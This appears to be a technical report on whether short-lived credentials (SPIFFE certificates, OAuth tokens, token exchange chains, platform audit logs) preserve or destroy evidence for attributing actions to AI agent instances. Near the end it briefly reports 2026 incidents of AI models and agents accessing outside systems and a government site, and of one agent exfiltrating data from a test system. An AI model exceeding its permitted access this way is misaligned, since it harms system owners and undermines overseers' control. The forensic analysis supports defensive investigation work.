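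The handshake signature would be good evidence if somebody saved it. Only a holder of the private key could have produced it. It covers values the server had just chosen, so nobody could have copied it from an earlier connection. A third party who had the decrypted handshake messages could check it months later.

The request to change the bank details comes after the handshake, and the client doesn't sign it. The accounting company can tell that the request came from the client, because only the client and the accounting service share the keys, and the service didn't write the request. The company can't prove this to anyone else, because its service could have used the same keys to produce exactly the same data. Even if the company showed a court a complete recording of the connection, the agent's operator could still argue that the company had fabricated the request.

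TLS software normally discards the handshake once the connection is open, and the application logs a name taken from the certificate. TLS checks the certificate when the connection opens, but the connection may stay open after the certificate expires. An action at 11:20 may therefore belong to a connection that the agent opened at 10:20 with an earlier certificate. An investigator who looks for the certificate that was valid at 11:20 may pick the wrong one.

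A client may also be able to resume an earlier session without signing a new handshake. NewReleases reports that SPIRE's developers disabled session resumption for connections to the SPIRE Server in version 1.14.3 because a resumed connection could bypass the check against the current trust bundle.

SPIFFE describes its certificates as authenticating a channel and its newer tokens as authenticating a single invocation. The proof that accompanies such a token can cover one action and its parameters, such as a change to one supplier's account number. If the accounting service saved the token, the proof and the request, a third party could check that someone with the agent's private key had approved that particular change. A proof that names only the accounting service would show much less. The extra detail is worthless unless the service also compares the proof with the request it received.

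### What a valid signature cannot show

A valid handshake signature shows that somebody used the workload's private key, but not that the workload was free of intruders. An intruder can take control of a program without changing any of the properties that SPIRE checks. The intruder's connections then carry the same name and the same kind of signature as the agent's.

The SPIFFE identity also doesn't show what prompted the action, or even that the action came from the agent's software. In some deployments a separate helper program holds the private key and opens connections for the agent, so another process that can reach the helper may be able to use the agent's identity.

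The problem grows when a request passes through several services. SPIFFE (2026) says that the fifth service in a chain can learn from a certificate that the fourth one called it, but not which user's request started the chain or whether an earlier service changed a payment amount or the target account. The SPIFFE group plans to address this with transaction tokens, which are short-lived signed tokens that contain a request's purpose, who made it and on whose behalf the workload acts. In August 2026 the group was still preparing to propose an experimental way for workloads to request these tokens.

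Theft of the issuer's signing key is worse, because the thief can create a certificate for any name in the trust domain, with no registration entry and without involving a SPIRE Agent. The thief can also choose the serial number and backdate the start date. The forged certificate passes the same checks as a genuine one. X.509 can restrict a signing key to certain names, but SPIFFE leaves this optional because many software libraries reject certificates that use the restriction. Even if the key were restricted to the company's own trust domain, a thief could still forge a certificate in the invoice agent's name.

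The risk depends partly on where the operator stores the signing key. SPIRE can keep it in a file on disk, in memory, or in an external key service such as Amazon's. An intruder who controls the server may be able to request signatures from an external service, but should not be able to copy the key and use it to forge certificates elsewhere weeks later.

Rotating signing keys helps the investigator by limiting how many certificates a stolen key casts doubt on. The theft of a key that was valid for 24 hours casts doubt on one day of certificates, compared with three months for a 90-day key. The investigator can establish this limit for certificates because the signing certificate contains its own start and end dates. A token-signing key in the bundle has no such dates, so the archive has to record them.

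Forged and genuine credentials may both be in circulation for some time after the operator discovers the theft of a signing key. In Defakto's system, most certificates are renewed within minutes once an operator marks a signing key as tainted, but tokens already issued remain valid for their full lifetime, 24 hours by default, according to Defakto's *Signing Key Rotation*. An investigator can look for SVIDs with no matching issuance record, or use an independent timestamp to show that a certificate existed before the theft. Forged tokens featured in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

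### One certificate after 84 days

Suppose SPIRE signed a certificate for the invoice agent at 10:00 on 2 March, valid until 11:00, and the agent changed the supplier's bank details at 10:20. The supplier sues, and an expert examines the evidence on 25 May, 84 days later. By then, on default settings, the SPIRE server has replaced its signing key more than eighty times.

In the favourable case, the accounting service saved the certificate with its log entry, the company archived the trust bundle of 2 March, and an independent timestamp shows that the certificate existed by 10:21. The expert takes these steps.

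1. The expert confirms that the archived bundle belonged to `acme.com` on 2 March. A matching copy from another company that trusted the same domain would be stronger evidence than the company's own archive.
2. The expert sets the checking software to 10:20 on 2 March and verifies the chain of signatures from the certificate to the archived key.
3. The expert applies SPIFFE's additional rules. The certificate must contain one SPIFFE ID with a path, and must not be of the kind that can sign other certificates.
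4. The expert compares the certificate's serial number with the one in the accounting log, and its dates with the timestamp.

If everything matches, the expert can conclude that by 10:21 the trust domain's signing key had been used to sign a certificate linking the invoice agent's name to a particular public key, and that the certificate was valid when the bank details changed. The timestamp gives only the latest time the certificate could have been signed, and the 10:00 start time is the issuer's own claim. If the accounting log is also accurate, someone with the matching private key opened the connection that carried the change. That points to one container if each copy had its own certificate, or to about eight copies in the earlier example of forty copies on five machines.

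The conclusion weakens in different ways depending on what is missing.

| Missing evidence | What the expert can still do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Archived public key | Read the name, dates and serial number in the certificate | Whether the issuer signed it, since anyone could write a certificate with those contents |
| SVID | Confirm which signing keys the trust domain used that day | Whether the issuer ever signed the certificate that the log refers to |
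| Trusted time | Verify the signature | Whether somebody with the signing key made the certificate later and backdated it |
| All three | Read the SPIFFE ID in the accounting log | Whether that log is accurate |

A missing SVID is harder to replace than a missing public key, which may turn up in a database backup or in a bundle that another company saved. The SPIRE Agent needs only the current certificate, and an expert can't reconstruct an old one from a name in a log.

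A certificate valid for a year would have made part of this easier, because the signing key would probably still be in the trust bundle in May and the agent might still be using the same certificate. But the expert would still need the timestamp to rule out backdating, and the bank details request would still have no signature of its own. The same serial number would also appear beside everything the agent did that year, so it would be less useful for identifying the container that acted on 2 March.

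## What remains of an OAuth token after it is rotated or revoked

An investigator with a saved copy of a SPIFFE certificate can still read its name and two dates and check its signature months later. An OAuth token, however, may be a random string that only the issuer can interpret, and only while the issuer keeps the matching record. What an investigator can recover therefore depends heavily on what the authorisation server stores, and the OAuth standards leave most of that to whoever builds the server.

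### One grant and three refreshes

Suppose the accounts clerk approves the invoice agent's access to the accounting service at 09:00 on 2 March. In OAuth, this approval is a grant. The authorisation server gives the agent a 30-minute access token, A1, and a refresh token, R1. The agent refreshes three times, and uses A3 to change the supplier's bank details at 10:20.

| Time | The agent sends | The agent receives | What stops working |
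|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The one-time code from the clerk's approval | A1 and R1 | The code |
| 09:30 | R1 | A2 and R2 | R1 (used), A1 (expired) |
| 10:00 | R2 | A3 and R3 | R2 (used), A2 (expired) |
| 10:30 | R3 | A4 and R4 | R3 (used), A3 (expired) |

Rotation replaces the tokens but leaves the grant in place. All eight tokens belong to the same clerk and the same OAuth client. Under the Internet Engineering Task Force's (IETF) security guidance, the refresh tokens must also stay within the scopes and services the clerk approved. An investigator who can connect A3 to the grant can therefore identify the clerk and the client, even though A3 stopped working at 10:30.

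To detect reuse, the server has to keep some record of old refresh tokens, which it wouldn't need if refresh tokens were permanent. If somebody presents R1 at 10:40, the server must be able to identify it as a token that it issued and that the agent has already used. It must also be able to link R1 to the same grant as R4, so that it can revoke R4.

That record can contain very little. The IETF guidance allows a server to include the grant's identifier in the refresh token, protected by a signature. Such a server could store only the newest refresh token for each grant and treat any older token with a valid signature as used. It would detect the reuse of R1 without recording when or from which network address the agent refreshed, or which access tokens the agent received. South recommends that operators of long-running agents keep audit logs of all authentication events, which would include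 these details.

### What a reused refresh token reveals

Suppose a thief copies R2 at 09:45. Either the thief or the agent may use it first, so the order of the requests doesn't identify the thief. A public client also has no secret it could use to prove its identity. The requests' network addresses might help if the server logged them.

The authorization server detects a stolen refresh token only if both the agent and the thief use it. If the agent finishes its task and never refreshes again, a thief can use its last refresh token without triggering an alert. The lack of an alert is therefore weak evidence that nobody stole a token.

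Reuse of a refresh token doesn't prove theft. If the connection drops before the server's reply arrives, the agent may try again with the old token. Two copies of the agent that load the same saved token will also reuse it when each tries to refresh. An operator running forty copies should probably rule out a shared token before looking for an intruder.

If there was a theft, rotation helps date it. R2 did not exist before 09:30, so the thief copied it between then and its second use. If the agent had used a single refresh token all year, the investigator would have had a much longer period to search. Dating the theft this way works only if the server recorded when it issued R2.

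### Self-contained and opaque tokens

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two main styles of access token. A self-contained token holds the authorisation data itself, usually with the issuer's signature, so a service can check it without contacting the issuer. An opaque token is a reference to data on the authorisation server, so the service has to query that server to interpret it.

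If A3 was self-contained and the accounting service saved it, an investigator can read its claims, such as the user, scopes and expiry time, and check its signature against an archived public key, as with a SPIFFE token. If A3 was opaque, it might look like `mF_9.B5f-4.1JqM`, and the investigator cannot derive the clerk's name from that string. Once the authorisation server deletes the matching row, the investigator can only compare a saved copy of A3 with other records that contain the same string or its hash.

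This supports the claim that part of the link between an action and the agent instance that took it can disappear with the credential. But the server destroys that link by deleting the token's row, and it doesn't have to delete the row when the token expires.

Opaque tokens also help investigators, because the accounting service checks the token with the authorisation server, which can log when the agent used it. With self-contained tokens, the authorisation server may be able to log only the refreshes. If another company runs the authorisation server, its log is a partly independent check on the accounting service's own. The authorisation server's log will have gaps if the accounting service reuses saved responses for later requests.

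### Asking the issuer about an old token

Introspection is the standard way for a service to check a token. As *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) specifies, the service sends the token to the authorisation server, which replies with whether it is active. For an active token, the reply can also include optional fields for the scopes, the client, the user who approved the access, the times of issue and expiry, and the token's identifier.

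If a token is inactive, the server should reply only that it is inactive. Richer writes that the server "SHOULD NOT include any additional information about an inactive token", including why it is inactive. This avoids revealing too much about the server's internal state to outsiders.

An investigator who submits A3 on 25 May would therefore get `{"active": false}`. The server would give the same reply if somebody had revoked A3, if it had never issued A3, or if the investigator's service had no permission to ask about it.

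This rule limits only what the server returns to a service, so the server's operator may still have the full record. An investigator with administrative access or a court order can ask for it. An investigator who has only a hash of A3 from a log can't use introspection, because it requires the token itself.

The accounting service can avoid the problem by saving the reply it received at 10:20, when A3 was still active. That reply could name the client and the clerk. It may not show everything A3 allowed, because the server can leave out scopes that don't concern the service asking. The standard's basic reply also has no signature, so a third party would have to trust that the accounting service saved it accurately.

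### What revocation ends, and what it may delete

An agent's program can ask the authorisation server to revoke a token it no longer needs. The server checks that the token belongs to that program and then invalidates it. Under the revocation standard, servers must support revoking refresh tokens and should support revoking access tokens. If a server supports both, revoking the refresh token R4 should also end every access token under the same grant. A server asked to revoke the access token A4 may also revoke R4, but doesn't have to.

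Revocation may take effect late. If A4 is self-contained, the accounting service can go on accepting it until 11:00 without receiving notice of the revocation. Ending access sooner requires extra communication between the authorisation server and the service, and the 2013 standard provided no common method for this. An authorisation log that shows a revocation at 10:40 therefore doesn't rule out actions under the same grant at 10:50.

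The agent's log of the revocation is also ambiguous, because the server sends the same success code whether it has just revoked a valid token or the token was already invalid. The code therefore doesn't prove that the token worked until that moment.

Revocation is more likely than rotation to cause the loss of records. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu write that revoking a token lets the server clean up the data associated with it, such as session data, and the underlying grant. They see this as good for security and privacy because it leaves fewer abandoned tokens to abuse. Revoked grants also disappear from the list of approved programs that a server may show its users, so if the clerk looks at that list in May, the invoice agent may not be on it.

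The standard permits this clean-up but doesn't require it, and a server can disable a grant while keeping an archived copy. An investigator also can't assume that a revoked token was stolen, because under the IETF guidance a server may revoke refresh tokens automatically after events such as a password change or logout.

### Exchanging one token for another

When a tool server or sub-agent needs to call another service, it can exchange the token it received for a new one. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines the procedure. The server or sub-agent sends the authorisation server a "subject token", which represents the person on whose behalf it is making the request. It can also send an "actor token", which represents the program that will act.

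Exchanging only a subject token results in impersonation. The new token names the clerk, so the accounting service treats its holder as the clerk. Some other part of the identity system may have information that a program is involved, but the standard doesn't require this. The new token may contain the identifier of the OAuth client that requested it, which would give an investigator a lead. Otherwise, the evidence of who acted is in the authorisation server's log of the exchange, if it kept one.

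With both tokens, the authorisation server can express delegation. The new token still names the clerk as its subject, and an `act` claim names the program that acts for the clerk. The server still decides whether to issue a token that names both.

#### A chain from clerk to sub-agent

Suppose the invoice agent runs a sub-agent in a separate container to enter changes to bank details, and each agent has its own credential. The chain could work as follows.

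1. The clerk approves the agent's access, and the agent receives token T1, which names the clerk.
2. The agent exchanges T1, along with its own actor token, for T2. T2 names the clerk as subject and the agent as actor. The agent sends T2 to the sub-agent with the task.
3. The sub-agent exchanges T2, along with its own actor token, for T3, which it sends to the accounting service.

T3 could then contain these claims:

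```json
{
  "aud": "https://accounting.example.com",
  "sub": "clerk@acme.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://acme.com/billing/bank-details",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://acme.com/billing/invoice-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` claim names the current actor, the sub-agent that sent the request. The `act` claim nested inside it names the invoice agent, which acted earlier. A longer chain would have more nested claims, with the earliest actor in the innermost one.

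Jones and colleagues describe the inner layers as a history trail. When deciding on access, a service must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". Even if the accounting service distrusts the invoice agent, it can't use the inner `act` claim to refuse the request. It can still save the claim, and if the token is signed, an investigator can later confirm that the authorisation server included the invoice agent in T3.

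T3 contains only the delegation history that the authorisation server included. If the server had left out the inner claim when it issued T3, the token would look like an ordinary one-step delegation. The `act` claims also contain no times, so T3 doesn't show when the invoice agent handed over the task.

Jones and colleagues treat the exchange of T2 for T3 as a one-time event, so later changes to T2 need not affect T3. For example, T3 may keep working after T2 is revoked. T3 also need not contain an identifier for T2, and without one, tracing T3 back to T2 requires the server's record of the exchange. The new token in the standard's example lasts one minute. A busy agent could make hundreds of such exchanges in a day.

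Another optional claim, `may_act`, names a party that is allowed to act for the subject. If T1 contained it, a saved copy would show that the invoice agent had permission to act for the clerk before it did so, but not that the clerk wanted this particular change.

Nested `act` claims in OAuth can describe a delegation chain of any length, but the standard has no common procedure for a service to verify each step. Otsuka and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that OAuth handles delegation well over one step but leaves longer chains completely unaddressed. Agents that work for a group are harder still, because a token with a single subject has no obvious place to record several people who all contributed to an instruction. South gives the example of an agent in a shared chat channel whose members have different permissions, and finds no popular protocol that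 supports it.

### Bearer tokens and tokens bound to a key

Even a token with a full chain of actors may not identify the program that sent it. If A3 was a bearer token, its appearance in the accounting log shows only that the sender had a copy.

Two standards bind a token to a private key, so that a copy of the token is useless without the key. In one of them, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, the agent's program generates a key pair and signs a short proof for every request. The authorisation server ties the token to the public key, and the service checks that each proof was signed with the matching private key. The proof covers the HTTP method, the URL without its query string, a timestamp, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token.

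*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, uses the certificate from a mutual TLS connection instead. The authorisation server records a hash of the certificate in the token or in its introspection reply. The agent must use the same certificate when it connects to the accounting service.

| Token | What the accounting service could save | What a third party could check later |
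|---|---|---|
| Bearer | The token | Who issued it, if it is self-contained and signed |
| Bound by DPoP | The token and the proof | That someone with the private key signed a proof for that address and that token |
| Bound to a certificate | The token and the certificate | That the token belongs with that certificate |

#### What binding adds to attribution

Binding a token to a key can narrow the search from an OAuth client to one running copy of it. If each container generates its own key, the key's hash distinguishes A3 from tokens that other copies obtained under the same client name, but the investigator still needs a record of which container had that key. Binding can also show which of two parties stole the token. If R2 is bound to the agent's key and someone presents it without a valid proof, the failed check shows that this sender didn't have the key.

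Under the DPoP specification by Fett and colleagues, if a client has its own permanent credential, the server ties its refresh tokens to the client's ID and login rather than to its DPoP key. This lets the client change its keys without losing its grants. Forty copies of an agent with one client login could therefore all use the same refresh token. But if the agent uses DPoP, each refresh request includes a proof that contains a public key, and a server that logs these keys could tell the copies apart if their keys differ.

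A saved DPoP proof is better evidence than an ordinary log entry because the accounting service could not have produced the signature itself. But the proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which is where the new account number would normally be. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep the method simple, and they allow developers to add further data to the proof. Without such additions, the proof might show that the key holder sent a change to a certain supplier's record, but not what the change was.

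The time in the proof also needs care, because the client chooses it. If the service supplies a fresh, unpredictable value for the client to include, the client must have made the proof after receiving that value. The hash of the access token provides a looser limit, since nobody could have made a proof for A3 before the server issued that token at 10:00. Frequent rotation narrows this limit, whereas a proof for a year-old token could have been made at almost any time in that year.

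When a program switches to a new certificate, access tokens bound to the old one stop working, and the program has to request new ones. On SPIRE's default settings this would happen about every 30 minutes, even if the tokens were supposed to last an hour. The investigator has more tokens to trace, but each contains or refers to the hash of the certificate it was bound to. The investigator can use that hash to find a SPIFFE ID only if somebody kept the certificate or a record that includes its hash.

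#### What binding leaves open

A valid signature, like a SPIFFE certificate, doesn't show whether an intruder controlled the program or what prompted the request. Keeping the key in special hardware stops an intruder from copying it, but Fett and colleagues acknowledge that the intruder can still create proofs while the client is online.

Binding a token to a key also adds little if containers share the key. If an operator stores one private key in a secrets manager and loads it into all forty containers, every proof verifies against the same public key, and the investigator cannot tell from the proof which container used the token.

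Even when clients have separate keys, the log may not show which key was used. Many services put a load balancer in front of the application to handle encrypted connections. Campbell and colleagues let the operator decide how the load balancer passes on details of the client's certificate. The application may check those details and then log only the user's name.

### Current rules for agents' tool connections

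A new version of the Model Context Protocol was adopted on 28 July 2026. It was still current in September, according to WorkOS (2026), which sells login software. Descope, another login vendor, says the authorisation rules are mostly unchanged, with some additions. Several of the changes affect what an investigator will find.

The new version removes sessions from the protocol. Previously, a tool server could give a connection a session number, which the agent's program included with later requests. An investigator might have used that number to group requests made under A2, A3 and A4. Under the list of changes published by Model Context Protocol (2026), servers that need to connect several calls issue their own reference values, which the program passes as ordinary tool arguments. A log that leaves out the arguments will therefore leave out these values too. Programs should also identify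 themselves on each request, but a service shouldn't treat this as proof of identity, because the programs supply this information themselves.

WorkOS reports that the protocol has also deprecated open registration in favour of Client ID Metadata Documents, where a program's client ID is the web address of a document describing it. This should make it easier to find out who published the software. It may also make installations harder to tell apart, because every copy of a product can use the same address, whereas open registration could give each installation its own ID.

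If a program stores client credentials, the Model Context Protocol requires it to keep them separate for each authorisation server and to register again if the server changes. The invoice agent may have one client ID at the accounting company and another at the email provider. If the accounting company replaced its authorisation server in April, the agent's current client ID may not match the one in the March log. An investigator can connect the two IDs only if somebody kept the old registration.

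The agent's program must name the tool server when it requests authorisation and again when it requests the token. The tool server must check that the token is meant for it. WorkOS says both rules are widely ignored. If a tool server skips the check, its log may contain tokens that the agent obtained for another service.

Not every deployment produces a chain of refresh tokens. According to the Model Context Protocol's guidance on refresh tokens, authorisation servers behave differently, particularly when a program doesn't explicitly request one. Two identical agents may therefore leave different trails, one with a refresh every half hour and the other with repeated approvals by the user. The access tokens are ordinarily bearer tokens, according to spinchange's notes on the protocol, so an operator who wants the evidence that key-bound tokens provide would have to add key binding.

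### Drafts on agent delegation

Two drafts submitted to the IETF in 2026 try to make the chain of actors more reliable. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent an actor across different kinds of token or to classify what type of entity it is. Consistent names would let an investigator follow the invoice agent from one company's tokens to another's. A type field could show that an actor was an AI agent, so that someone reading the log might not have to guess this from the actor's name. The April version of the draft expired on 1 November 2026.

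*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the weak standing of earlier actors by proposing rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating an actor chain through successive token exchanges. The draft defines six variants, three with "declared" chains and three with "verified" ones. In each group, the token can disclose the full chain, a subset of it or only the current actor.

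These variants trade off accountability against privacy, as discussed in an earlier version published by the IETF. A company may not want its accounting provider to learn which internal agents handled an invoice. If the company discloses only the current actor, the provider's log will contain the name of the bank-details sub-agent, and the investigator will have to look for the invoice agent in other records. Both drafts are individual submissions, so services that accept agents' tokens today are not required to follow either.

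## Tracing an action through issuance records and logs

When an issuer hands out a certificate or token, it can log which workload received it, where and when. This issuance record can outlast the credential, so an investigator who has the record may not need the credential itself, just as a hotel's records can show which guest had an expired key card. The main reply to the claim that rotation destroys evidence depends on these records.

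### The argument that short lifetimes help

Suppose forty copies of an invoice agent share one permanent API key. The accounting log records the same key for every action they take all year, so an investigator can't use it to tell which copy acted. If each copy has its own five-minute token instead, a token in the log narrows the search to one copy and five minutes of work.

In *Do Your CI/CD Pipelines Need Identities?*, Davé (2025) recommends a separate identity and a short-lived credential for each run of the automated pipelines that build and release software. Davé, who runs marketing at the identity software vendor Aembit, promises "better forensics" and one audit trail of which run touched which system. Palo Alto Networks makes a similar case for its own identity product in *Why Cryptographically Verifiable SPIFFE Identity is Key to Scaling AI Agents* (2026). It argues that an audit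 log for a shared key shows only that somebody used the credential, whereas SPIFFE links every action to an agent's identity.

Much of the benefit they describe comes from giving each copy or run of an agent its own credential, and would remain if those credentials were permanent. Palo Alto Networks' example ID, `spiffe://acme.com/agent/checkout`, looks like the name of a role. If forty checkout agents share it, the ID in the audit log won't show which one acted, which is the same weakness the company finds in shared keys.

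| | Permanent credential | Five-minute credential |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by forty copies | 40 candidates | 40 candidates |
| One for each copy | 1 candidate, using a list of 40 keys | 1 candidate, using a log that grows by 480 entries an hour |

The claim that rotation destroys evidence is partly right, as the bottom row shows. With permanent keys, the operator needs to keep only a short list. With five-minute tokens, attribution may depend on a log that gains 11,520 entries a day. Someone has to decide to keep that log, although it is easy to store, since a year of entries at 500 bytes each would take up about two gigabytes.

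The reply therefore holds under four conditions:

1. The issuer gave the credential to only one copy.
2. The issuer logged an identifier for the credential, together with something that identifies the copy.
3. The service logged the same identifier beside the action.
4. Both log entries still exist when the investigation begins, along with any record needed to interpret them, such as which container had a certain name.

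An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine also calls for a mapping between each agent and its credentials. It suggests picking one consequential action that an agent took last week and trying to reconstruct it from existing records, a test that would suit these conditions.

There is some evidence that identity logs are a good place to look. *CUSTOS* (Srinivasan and Paramadilok, 2026) tested how much of a full record of an access decision each of five public datasets could fill in, including who acted, on what and with what result. Identity logs filled 64–75% of the fields, and network traffic logs filled 18–30%. The study measured only whether the fields were present, so the result doesn't show that an investigator could join entries from different logs. Keeping the full record for every request reduced the throughput of the study's test gateway by 1.9–3.0%.

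### How four platforms connect credentials to actions

#### Kubernetes

Kubernetes gives a pod a signed token for calling its API server, the program through which other software starts, changes and deletes containers. *KEP-4193*, the design document for recent improvements to these tokens, describes how an administrator can trace their use. The API server puts a random identifier in each token and records it in the audit entries for the request that created the token and for every request that uses the token.

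In the document's example, an administrator called Bob notices strange requests from an unknown service account. He copies the token identifier from one of them and searches for the entry that recorded the token's issuance, which shows who requested it. If the requester was also using a token, Bob can look up that token in the same way.

As of Kubernetes 1.32, operators can no longer turn off these identifiers. However, the API server writes an audit log only if the operator has given it an audit policy. In Google's managed version of Kubernetes, the API server's log contains the identifier for any call made with a signed token, according to Google Cloud's *Verify identity issuance and usage*.

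An investigator may be unable to match an action to a token's issuance record if the agent used the token outside the Kubernetes API server. If the agent presents a Kubernetes token to an accounting service, for example, the API server doesn't log what happens there, so the accounting service has to log the token's identifier. The token also contains the names of the pod and the machine. If the accounting service logs those too, the investigator can identify the pod even after the issuance record is gone.

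#### Amazon Web Services

On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program can "assume a role", which means exchanging proof of its identity for temporary credentials with that role's permissions. CloudTrail, the AWS logging service, is on as soon as a customer creates an account. According to AWS, the log entry for the exchange includes the new credentials' key ID but not the secret key. Entries for later calls made with those credentials contain the same key ID. They typically identify the role but not the user behind it, so the investigator has to trace the key ID back to the exchange.

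The caller also chooses a session name, which appears in later log entries. If all forty copies use `invoice-agent`, the name doesn't identify which one acted, but an administrator can require a specific value.

Another option is the source identity, which is text that the program can't change once it is set. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that it persists when a program uses one role to assume another, so the investigator doesn't have to follow a series of key IDs. Administrators have to set this up, and they also have to control who supplies the value, because AWS doesn't. The value can have at most 64 characters and can't include slashes or colons, so it can hold a random instance number but not a SPIFFE ID.

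CloudTrail doesn't capture the source identity when an AWS service carries out an action on a person's behalf. If a user assumes a role that belongs to another customer, that customer's log shows the caller's account number and an internal ID instead of the user's name, and it omits refused attempts to assume the role. CloudTrail records the deletion of a single stored file, which it classes as a "data event", only if an administrator has turned on logging for data events.

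#### Microsoft Entra

Microsoft says that Entra, the login service for its business software, puts two identifiers in each access token. One is a session ID shared by all tokens that result from the same interactive sign-in, and the other is a token identifier unique to that access token. Both appear in Entra's sign-in log and in the logs for email, files, Teams and Graph, the interface that programs use to reach these services. An investigator tracing a file deletion can search the sign-in log for the token identifier recorded in the file log.

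A reader commented under Microsoft's *Strengthen identity threat detection and response with linkable token identifiers* that many Teams log entries lacked these identifiers. A Microsoft employee replied in July 2025 that Entra now includes the session ID by default. To search the Graph log this way, the customer first has to send it to a separate analysis service.

Since the session ID comes from an interactive sign-in, an agent that runs under its own account may have only the token identifier. An agent that uses the accounts clerk's sign-in has the clerk's session ID, so that ID groups the agent's work with the clerk's. Some email log entries that combine several operations, or that come from background processes, have neither identifier. The token identifier is called `UniqueTokenId` in the email log and `SignInActivityId` in the Graph log, so a search under one name will miss entries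 under the other.

#### GitHub

GitHub includes a hash of the token in its audit log. Tokens are long random strings, so a reader of the log can't work out the token from its hash. GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* explains that this covers personal access tokens, OAuth tokens and tokens for GitHub Apps. The log also shows the token's scopes where applicable, so an investigator can see what the token allowed. For some events, GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* also lists a token ID and a request ID.

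The hash groups everything done on GitHub with one token, but it doesn't show which copy of an agent had the token. To find that out from the hash, the investigator needs either the token itself or a log entry in which the agent's program recorded the hash. Rotation can leave the investigator without the token, because an agent normally discards the old token when it gets a new one. The operator can make sure the hash is still traceable by having the program log it when it receives each token.

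The log may not include ordinary API requests. In an older enterprise edition, GitHub recorded them only if an administrator turned on that logging, and made them available only by streaming the log to another system.

### Tracing one deletion at 14:07:12

Suppose forty copies of the invoice agent share one SPIFFE ID. Each copy requests its own five-minute token and replaces it as soon as it expires, so the issuer creates 480 tokens an hour. At 14:07:12, one copy deletes payment records from the accounting service.

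When every log survives, the accounting log contains the token's identifier. The issuer's log shows that the issuer gave that token to copy 17 at 14:05:40, with an expiry time of 14:10:40, so copy 17 is the only candidate. The investigator still needs the agent's own log to find the conversation that led to the deletion, but only the part from copy 17.

If the issuer's log has expired, the investigator knows which token was used but not which of the forty copies had it. The token's identifier can still be used to group requests. For example, it might show that the same token was used to open invoice 5531 a minute before the deletion. If only one copy's saved conversation mentions that invoice, that copy probably had the token.

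If the issuer's log survives but the accounting service logged no token identifier, the investigator has to search by name and time. At 14:07:12, forty tokens were valid, one for each copy. The log may contain a network address that narrows this down, if someone can still establish which container was using it.

Clock differences make a search by time match more tokens. If the accounting service's clock may be up to three minutes fast or slow, the deletion happened between 14:04:12 and 14:10:12 by the issuer's clock. A copy that renews its token every five minutes has an average of 2.2 tokens valid at some point in those six minutes, so about 88 tokens from the forty copies fit. The number of candidate copies stays at forty unless Kubernetes replaced a container during that time, which would add another.

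| What the investigator has | Tokens that fit | Copies that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Every log, with token identifiers | 1 | 1 |
| Every log, with token identifiers but unreliable clocks | 1 | 1 |
| Service log with the token identifier, but no issuer's log | 1 | 40 |
| Both logs, but no token identifier at the service | 40 | 40 |
| Both logs, no token identifier and unreliable clocks | About 88 | 40 or more |

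In every row where the trace fails, the investigator is left with about as many copies as with a permanent shared key. Short-lived tokens do worse only when compared with permanent keys unique to each copy.

Clock accuracy matters more if the issuer's log is missing and the investigator tries to make up for it with other records. Suppose the accounting service saved the token's time of issue, 14:05:40, and each copy's program logged when it received new tokens. If renewals are spread randomly over each five-minute period, there is about an 88% chance that no other copy renewed in the same second as copy 17. The time of issue would therefore usually identify the copy if the clocks agree to the second. If they could be off by three minutes either way, the time of issue wouldn't rule out any copy, because every copy renews at least once in six minutes.

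Token identifiers can also help correct the clocks. Nobody can use a token before the issuer creates it. If the accounting log shows a token's first use at 14:03:00 and the issuer's log shows its creation at 14:05:40, the accounting service's clock must be at least two minutes and 40 seconds behind the issuer's. Short lifetimes limit errors in the other direction, because a service that checks expiry times with a clock more than five minutes fast would reject every five-minute token as expired, and somebody would probably notice.

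### Retention periods and discovery delays

An investigator can join two logs only while both still exist, so the shorter retention period sets the time limit. These were the standard periods in 2025 for some of the logs above.

| Log | Standard retention in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Entra sign-in log | 30 days on paid plans, 7 days on the free plan |
| CloudTrail event history | 90 days |
| Microsoft 365 audit log, which covers email, files and Teams | 180 days |
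| GitHub audit log | 180 days, but 7 days for Git operations such as downloading code |

Customers can keep the entries longer by copying them elsewhere. On AWS, for example, an administrator can set up a "trail" that continuously copies CloudTrail entries to the customer's own storage. Operators who run Kubernetes or SPIRE themselves choose how long to keep their logs.

Several AI agent incidents in 2026 took longer to discover than some of these logs last.

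| Incident | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model enters the Medicare statistics portal, June | OpenAI's security team documents it by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Claude models reach outside systems, from April | Anthropic begins its review on 23 July | 84 to 113 days for the earliest incidents |
| OpenAI agents access a New South Wales government site, June | OpenAI finds it on 29 September | 91 to 120 days |

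After any of the delays in the table, a customer on Entra's standard settings could still have found a file deletion and its token identifier in the Microsoft 365 log. Entra would have deleted the matching sign-in record weeks earlier, so the trace would have had no issuer's log. CloudTrail's standard history would have covered the Medicare incident but not the New South Wales one.

These cases probably overstate the typical delay, because the companies found them by searching old records. Discovery can be much faster with monitoring. When an agent in a UK AI Security Institute evaluation sent data out of a test system, monitoring detected it and staff contained the incident within an hour, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

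#### Storm-0558 and Microsoft's missing logs

A 2023 intrusion shows that evidence that survives credential rotation can still be lost when its retention period ends. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China obtained one of the company's signing keys and used it to forge tokens and read email at more than twenty organisations, including the US State Department. The department noticed the intrusion because it paid for a more detailed email log than Microsoft's standard plan included.

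In September 2023, Microsoft suggested the key had leaked after a system crash in 2021, but said that because of its retention policies it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft. It later said it had not found a crash file containing the key. When the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported in 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

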